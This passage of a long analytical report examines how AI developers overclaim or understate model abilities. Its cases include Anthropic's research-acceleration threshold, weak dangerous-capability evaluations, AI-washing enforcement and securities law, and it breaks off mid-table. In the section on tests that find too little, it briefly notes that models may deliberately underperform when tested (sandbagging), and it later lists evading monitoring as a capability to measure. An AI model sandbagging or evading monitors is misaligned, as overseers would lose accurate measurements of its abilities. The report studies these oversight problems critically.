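Some overclaims probably happen because people don't check good news carefully enough. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, the OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil later deleted the post. On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers.

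A deliberate lie would have made little sense, since the person best placed to refute it was certain to see it. GPT-5 had also done something useful by finding old solutions, which can be very hard to find when their authors use different terms. In a later collection of scientific case studies, OpenAI listed rediscoveries separately from new results and warned that the cases were "curated illustrations" and not a systematic sample. The original claim is now a poor guide to what AI can do in mathematics. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous 1946 conjecture by Erdős.

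### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

A developer can also make a model sound powerful by calling it dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from general release but let selected organisations use it to secure their software, through a programme called Project Glasswing that offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

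Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. Altman runs a direct competitor, but others with less at stake also had doubts. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that Anthropic's test conditions were unclear. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin was "50/50" on the question.

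A warning can attract customers and still be true, so Anthropic's motives don't show whether its warning is accurate. Withholding a model loses the developer sales, which makes the warning more credible than praise that loses it no money, although free credits cost the developer less than their list price. Outside tests are better evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Mythos Preview performed better than earlier models, with a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps.

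Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed the two abilities separately. For exploiting known flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the underlying scores came from the developers themselves, but AISI's tests support the same conclusion.

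Epoch also found reasons for some of the scepticism. Several comparisons that put GPT-5.5 level with Anthropic's Mythos had used an early version of Mythos, which really was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for a very large amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better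 than earlier tools. Curl was a hard test, though, because other AI scanners had already checked the code. Epoch thinks Mythos does raise fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws therefore holds up well, but its claim about finding them may have been too strong. This evidence does not fit the charge that the whole warning was marketing.

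### Claims that outsiders can check, and results that don't flatter

Mathematics lets developers make claims that nobody has to take on trust. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer program checked every step, so readers can rely on the proof despite OpenAI's interest in the result. They only have to check that the theorem it proves is the one OpenAI announced, including details such as the outside force.

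The check does not cover how OpenAI found the proof. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work by a single agent, so a customer with one agent should not expect to reproduce the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof also does not show how many other problems the agents tried and failed to solve, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from a list of successes.

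Results released in bulk need more caution. On 6 October, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI recorded the corrections in a public revision history, which is how an honest developer should handle such mistakes.

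OpenAI also publishes some unflattering figures about its own use of AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, it estimated how often its agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the results:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
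| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even in October, agents failed on more than half of the shorter tasks. Their success rate between August and mid-October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop".

The trend makes the agents look far better than the success rates themselves do, but OpenAI cautioned that it may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Such changes could have a large effect. At the reported rates, a team that split its requests equally between monitoring and that kind of coding would have a success rate of 52%. If it switched to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, its rate would rise to about 66% with the same agents. OpenAI deserves credit for stating the problem, because an outsider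 could not have seen it in the averages.

Such candour about weak results is still uneven. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the first edition, in 2023, ten developers met on average 62% of the criteria on capabilities but only 24% of those on risks. The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 edition used different criteria. In 2025, developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of that edition, gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosure of its main sources of licensed data. Developers have good reason to withhold some information about risks, because detailed results on biological weapons or hacking could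 help an attacker. But a developer can give the same reason when it mainly wants to avoid alarming regulators.

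## When do AI developers understate their models' abilities?

Developers benefit from understating their models' abilities when their audience can restrict their work or copy their methods. Underclaiming is harder to document than overclaiming, because a customer may notice that a model falls short of its advertised score but can't notice an ability that nobody looked for. The most closely examined case so far concerns one phrase in a report Anthropic published in August 2026.

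### What a low estimate is worth

Several developers have safety policies built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company says it will add safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself. By the time its models reach it, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. It also plans ambitious security projects, and wants its own staff to find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes do. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judged in August that the company was not close to having all of this, so reaching the threshold early would have been awkward. It would not have been ruinous, because the policy puts the most demanding measures in a separate list of recommendations for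 the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

Developers write these thresholds themselves, so a company that dislikes a result can change the threshold instead of the measurement. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold.

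Governments can impose more serious consequences. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

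Other developers will have noticed that Anthropic had spent the spring publicizing how good its models were at breaking into software. Still, the order doesn't prove that high test scores lead to punishment. Anthropic was already in a long dispute with the US national security establishment, and a company on better terms with the government might have received an informal request instead.

Developers also have a reason to hide their models' abilities from rivals. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

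A developer can also keep a whole model to itself. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared stronger than its best product and that it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anyone who judged the company by its products would have underestimated it, though the size of the error depends on the measure. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. That is about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's own past work, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

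### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's research threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring greater acceleration. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

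The August document was a risk report, a developer's published argument about how dangerous its models are, and covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and that it had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because the models were becoming harder to measure with its best internal benchmarks.

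METR also read a private version of the report. In that version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator. It criticised the public version for understating the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

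At an acceleration of 1.97, a year brings about 23.6 months' worth of progress at the old rate, which is about 11 days short of the 24-month threshold. An acceleration of 1.3 would also miss the threshold, but would bring less than 16 months' worth.

A perfectly sceptical reader would have guessed that the figure was close to 2. Grossman's argument about the apples applies in reverse to a company that prefers a low estimate, so Anthropic would have written "less than 1.5" if it could have. But the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many real readers are not sceptical enough to make that inference.

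The public statement may well have been true. If the error in the 1.97 estimate followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the true acceleration exceeded 2, and a smaller chance if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high. Even a figure above 2 would not have made the statement false unless the condition about automation was also met. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come mostly from other causes, though it believed that AI had since become a key factor.

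METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. The risk could be low even if the models had nearly or actually crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report described a doubling as a potential early warning, and the company most feared a far larger, self-reinforcing acceleration. Whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03 hardly changes the danger, but it matters more for how far readers can trust the next report.

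METR had made a similar criticism of the same section in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but found that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, replied on X to METR's broader assessment, published the same day as its review of the August report. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed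 up.

### What Anthropic told investors

By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and amended it twice within about two weeks. Zinner compared the versions:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Research faster, but not yet twice as fast |
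| 26 October | Original filing | Might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | Had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Had met the threshold, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

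The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

A prospectus has different readers from a risk report. Companies that leave serious risks out of a prospectus can face lawsuits from investors, so lawyers tend to favour including them. In this case the risk was also part of the sales pitch, because shareholders may see news that AI is about to double the pace of research as a sign of success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without such AI.

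The change between August and November therefore fits the incentives, but it also fits the evidence, because estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in one for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 in METR's assessment, which included newer internal models. Four days before Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public text that it had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

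The best explanation for the gap between the two versions of the report is that its writers preferred the calmer "less than 2" to "about 2", possibly without noticing. Honest uncertainty explains why Anthropic did not declare the threshold met in August, but it doesn't explain the gap, because Anthropic was equally uncertain in both versions. Secrecy doesn't explain it either, because "about 2" helps rivals no more than "less than 2" does. Caution could justify waiting for better evidence before announcing that a threshold had been met, but a cautious risk report would also have warned readers that the company might already be past it.

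Deliberate deception seems much less likely. Anthropic gave the fuller version to an outside evaluator that later published a review. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts, although it could have waited for results.

Outsiders can't check the November statement either. Zinner points out that the filing does not name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. If the forecasts turn out to be too high, Anthropic will have understated the acceleration to the public in August and overstated it to investors in November, though there is so far no evidence of the overstatement.

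### Tests that find too little

A developer can understate a model's abilities by testing it badly. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. He argued that all three underestimated their models because their tests failed to draw out the models' full abilities, and that they published too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

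Stein-Perlman mainly complained that the companies usually did not explain why their results, many of which looked strong, implied that the models were safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests in its report, but OpenAI placed the model below its threshold without showing how the scores led to that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic named cut-off scores for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the cut-offs meant or which tests its decision depended on.

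The companies may have been right about the models. Answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one, and a model can outscore experts on a written test while being little help to a beginner in a laboratory. But a developer that relies on this argument has to make it explicitly, and preferably state in advance what result would change its mind, because otherwise it can explain away any score.

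Developers can elicit a model's abilities poorly without bad intentions. Because sales depend on launch benchmarks, companies have a strong incentive to find the best settings for them, but little incentive to show that a model is more dangerous than expected. Weak elicitation can lower scores substantially, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and a similar mistake in a test of hacking or biology could leave a model well below a threshold it would otherwise cross. Developers sometimes err on the side of caution, however. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

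In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Under this standard, developers should explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and human or other baselines performed, and how the results led to the final judgment.

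According to Stein-Perlman, the three reports fall short of this standard in different ways. Google DeepMind's lacked a human baseline. OpenAI's had one for most tests but did not explain how the results led to its judgment. Anthropic's gave cut-off scores, which are part of that explanation, but not the reasoning behind them. All three omitted details of elicitation that a reader would need to judge whether a low score meant a weak model or a weak test. A developer could run a poor test and still comply with STREAM by describing it in full, but outsiders could then see that the test was poor.

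Even good tests are becoming too easy to show the limits of models' abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set a limit from the results. It judged the model roughly on trend and probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past models and on information from Anthropic. Models may also deliberately underperform when tested, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic's August report covers this as a risk.

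### When a limit depends on the score

The incentive to score low would grow if rules for slowing AI development depended on measured capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

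Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well, such as solving scientific problems or writing code. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI models:

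| Model | Approximate pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. That 12-point gap is about eight months of progress at the rate Mowshowitz used for Model 2.

According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the loss figure by changing how they set up training or format the test. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit ignores and which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Inspectors could not simply compare companies' figures, because each company measures loss with its own code and only the trends are comparable.

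Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Kaplan criticised Pachocki's idea, but he also called the article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Anthropic favours combining several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than pretraining loss is, but they depend more on elicitation and judgment. The research speedup is also the quantity that Anthropic described as less than 2.

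Rules that apply above a threshold of training compute are harder to evade by testing a model badly, but they can miss capable models. California's law on frontier models applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that.

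Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving AI, regardless of how the resulting models score on tests. Under such a rule, a developer gains nothing from a low test result but can gain from relabelling ordinary research as safety work. Westover and Sheffield therefore want a definition that still works when research is relabelled, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than exempt real capabilities research.

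Penalties could deter developers from deliberately running weak tests, but they would have to be severe. Suppose that reaching a limit delays a developer by three months, that a weak test would hide that the limit had been reached, and that inspectors catch one weak test in ten. The developer then gains on average from cheating unless the penalty for being caught is worse than a 30-month delay. Outsiders would struggle to tell a deliberately weak test from one that staff ran out of time to do properly, so few regulators would impose such a penalty.

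Developers also want to show customers high scores, so they will keep looking for the settings that produce them, and this makes an easier check possible. A regulator could require safety tests to use at least the tools, memory and computing time behind the scores in the launch announcement. To make a model look weak, a developer would then have to advertise lower scores. The check would not work for a model that was never launched, such as Model 2. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data, which could cover such models.

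## How far does the law deter false claims about AI products?

US law is fairly good at punishing companies that claim to have AI products that don't exist, but it does much less about flattering descriptions of real ones. Courts and regulators usually act only if a statement is false or misleading, and specific enough for someone to rely on. Many launch scores that misled readers, such as o3's result on FrontierMath, were accurate under the conditions the developer used, so they would be hard to challenge.

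AI washing means making false or inflated claims about whether a product or business uses AI or what its AI does. Two federal agencies have brought the best-known civil cases: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

### From missing AI to invented profits

In the simplest cases, a company claims to have AI that it doesn't have. In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had claimed that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but the SEC found that it did not have the AI capabilities it claimed. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its platform as offering expert forecasts driven by AI. Delphia agreed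 to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

In April 2025, U.S. federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Nate promised to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that Saniger told investors AI handled everything except a few "edge cases", when the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. It also alleges that he raised more than $40 million and restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate, telling staff it was a trade secret.

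A company can also have real AI and misstate how well it performs. Presto Automation sold a system that took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto's own version used software to turn the customer's speech into text, and workers, mostly in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered the order. They did this for every order until June 2023, when Presto began testing a better version that still needed them about 70% of the time. Yet Presto had stated in five registration documents that the product eliminated human order taking.

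Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in by a worker in Manila counted as automated. It later disclosed that its own technology averaged 85% even on that definition. One executive had objected internally in January 2023 that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto also used another company's AI at its largest customer while calling it "our technology".

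DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without evidence for its main claim. According to the FTC, the company never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and hired no lawyers to check its quality. In letters to people who had commented on the settlement, the FTC also alleged that DoNotPay falsely claimed the service could check a business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify subscribers, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer unless it had sufficient evidence.

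The FTC announced that case in September 2024 as one of five in Operation AI Comply. Three of the others concerned inflated business results. According to VentureBeat, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine sold online shops that AI would supposedly make profitable. The promised income mattered more than the technology, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) thought the deceptive-marketing cases would have been unremarkable without the connection to AI. An August 2025 update to Werner's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (2024) reports that the FTC won permanent bans against the operators of the first two businesses, where alleged losses exceeded $35 million, and shut down the third.

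The FTC used the announcement to warn other vendors. Inside Global Tech (2024) reports that the agency wanted concrete data behind any claim about how much money a business opportunity would make. The agency also distinguished between using an AI tool to develop a product and selling a product that contains AI.

### Small penalties and slow cases

The civil penalties in these cases were small. If the SEC caught one such adviser in ten, a $225,000 penalty would average $22,500 per adviser, so it would outweigh only gains smaller than that. Presto received about $59 million from two share sales while it was making misleading statements, and The D&O Diary, a blog about lawsuits against company directors, notes that the SEC imposed no civil penalty. The SEC had considered Presto's poor finances and its cooperation. A penalty would also have fallen partly on the shareholders whom Presto had misled.

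The risk of an investigation is a deterrent in addition to any penalty, because an investigation is expensive and can frighten off customers. A founder facing prison also has more to lose than a company facing a fine. Investigations can also lead companies to correct false claims well before a case ends. Presto corrected its statements between October and December 2023, after learning that the SEC was looking into them, and the SEC issued its order in January 2025.

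Legal action often comes long after a company has taken the money. Fortune (2025) notes that The Information had reported Nate's use of human labour in 2022, three years before the charges. A startup that expects to build the missing technology within a year may see a false claim as only temporarily false, and some such startups will build it in time and never face a case.

SEC enforcement actions of all kinds fell 40% in two years, from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The enforcement division has also lost hundreds of employees, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. Its leaders say that they don't measure success by the number of cases and want to focus on fraud, harm to ordinary investors and charges against individuals. If the SEC applies that focus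 to AI, it could deter AI washing better than more fines against companies would.

David Woodcock, who became the division's director in May 2026, said in an October interview that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures. Investors were worried about an AI bubble at the time. He said that where companies fail to make accurate disclosures about important matters, "then enforcement will be present" (Prentice 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He named no companies, so his remarks are a warning and not evidence of new cases.

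The SEC has not written special rules for claims about AI. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) describes a June 2024 statement in which SEC staff said they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025, an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI. Neither the statement nor the recommendation is binding. Requiring a definition would help, because a company can currently say it "uses AI" when it means anything from a frontier model to an old statistical formula.

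### What the class-action figures measure

Investors can also sue, usually as a class of everyone who bought a company's shares during a certain period. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025. The 15 cases accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion in its Disclosure Dollar Loss index, or 73%.

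For each lawsuit, the index takes the company's market value on the trading day before the class period ends and subtracts its value on the trading day after. The period typically ends when the alleged truth becomes public. If a company's value falls from $100 billion to $90 billion, the lawsuit adds $10 billion to the index, even if the company announced poor sales on the same day or the whole market fell. Cornerstone Research therefore warns against treating the index as a sign of liability or a measure of damages.

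A few very large companies account for most of the losses. Three AI-related lawsuits involve losses of about $373 billion, or about 83% of the $450 billion from cases with losses of at least $5 billion each. The other twelve AI-related lawsuits total about $12 billion.

The count of lawsuits is also a poor measure of AI washing. Cornerstone Research counts lawsuits with AI-related allegations against companies that develop AI, use it or make equipment for it. Six of the 15 lawsuits concerned data centres or hardware, and may have little to do with what AI systems can do. Lawyers look for large falls in share prices, so the number of lawsuits can rise because AI shares have become more volatile, even if companies are not lying more.

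A filing contains one side's allegations, which no court has yet tested. Many cases fail, and most of the rest settle without a verdict. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, 2026) reports 56 dismissals and 39 settlements of securities class actions of all kinds in the first half of 2026, using counts from two different research firms. Only three cases reached a jury verdict in that period, and the defendants won two of them.

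Cases that settled took a median of 3.7 years, so a typical AI lawsuit filed in early 2026 will settle in late 2029, if it settles. For the main type of fraud claim, the median settlement was 5.4% of a standard estimate of investors' losses. A settlement doesn't show who was right, because a company can settle a weak case to avoid the cost of a trial, and investors can accept a low offer in a strong one.

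### The safest things to say

US law leaves companies a lot of room for optimism. Courts dismiss legal claims over vague praise, which they call puffery, because a reasonable person would not rely on a word like "revolutionary". The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, or if leaving out facts about the opinion's basis makes it misleading.

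Forecasts have the strongest protection. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win a private lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Many courts treat meaningful warnings as a sufficient defence on their own, so they can protect even a forecast that the speaker did not believe. The Act does not limit cases brought by the SEC or protect false statements about the present.

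The rules treat four possible statements by a vendor of customer-service AI very differently:

| Statement | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| "Our agent resolves 80% of complaints without human help" | Liability possible if the figure is wrong or hides remote workers |
| "Our agent is transforming customer service" | Usually puffery |
| "We believe our agent is the best available" | Protected if sincere and not misleading about its basis |
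| "We expect agents to handle most complaints by 2030", with specific warnings | Usually protected against private lawsuits if the company is listed |

The first statement is the most useful to a customer and the riskiest for the vendor. Suppose the vendor believes the 80% figure, and publishing it would add $10 million in profit. If there is a 5% chance that the figure is wrong and costs the vendor $40 million in legal bills and damages, the expected gain falls to $8 million. Even an honest vendor would then do better with a vague promise that adds $9 million at almost no legal risk.

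Presto's case fits this pattern. The company told investors it had great potential in a very large market, but the SEC's findings concerned statements about the present: whose technology it was, whether people took the orders, and what the 95% figure measured.

The incentive to make grand predictions has limits. Developers still publish dozens of exact benchmark scores at every launch, because customers want them and a correct score carries little legal risk. The incentive is probably strongest among vendors whose customers don't ask for test results.

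Saying nothing is also often legally safe. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's main anti-fraud rule does not let investors sue over a pure omission, only over one that makes another statement misleading. A developer that says nothing about a disappointing test is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that calls its model the best on every test it ran. Reporting only some results carries a legal risk between the two, and a footnote explaining the test conditions, like OpenAI's on ARC-AGI-3, makes a lawsuit harder to win.

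### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

Securities law applies to private companies too, as the charges over Nate show. But a developer that lists its shares faces many more potential plaintiffs, and a public share price makes their losses easy to calculate.

The registration documents for the shares carry the greatest legal risk. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over an important false statement or a missing required fact without proving that it meant to deceive. The 1995 protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, although courts apply a similar, older doctrine to forecasts with specific warnings. Only one of the 15 AI-related lawsuits included a Section 11 claim, while all 15 used Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires investors to show intent or recklessness.

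Once listed, a company has to file regular reports and maintain a process for checking them. The SEC found that Presto had no such process and that nobody there was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. But listing also gives a company the protection for forecasts, so its executives can speak more freely about the distant future on an earnings call than they could in the prospectus.

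A company's warnings about danger become part of its legal defence, because the possibility that AI may prove too dangerous to release, or that governments may restrict it, is a reason why a sales forecast could fail. Lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to add many such warnings, and investors learn little from a long list about which dangers are likely.

In May 2026, a federal appeals court held in *Smith v. The Gap*, a case about unsold clothes, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already materialised. But the court rejected a rule that would make every such warning unlawful, according to Cornerstone Research's summary of the case. Gap won because all clothing retailers sometimes misjudge demand, and no reasonable investor would have taken the warning to mean that Gap had not done so.

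By the same reasoning, a developer could probably keep warning that its models "may" make mistakes, since everyone knows they do. Its legal position would be weaker if it wrote that it "may" reach a capability threshold it had already reached. Anthropic changed its wording on this point before its prospectus was final, from saying that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold to saying that it had done so.

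A stock market listing also gives investors' lawyers a reason to compare what a developer tells shareholders with its risk reports. A company that describes its models as limited in one document and transformative in the other would give them evidence. This should discourage open contradictions, but a developer can avoid them by making both documents vaguer.

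## What do companies that buy AI gain by misreporting how well it works?

Companies that buy AI usually gain more by announcing a success than a failure, which makes AI look more useful than it is. The workers who use it often do best to say nothing, so some of its benefits go unreported. Honest reports can also be wrong, because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them.

### From the worker to the investor

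A claim such as "AI has cut our costs by 20%" usually passes through several people who each have a stake in the figure.

| Person | Possible gain from reporting success | Possible gain from reporting failure or keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
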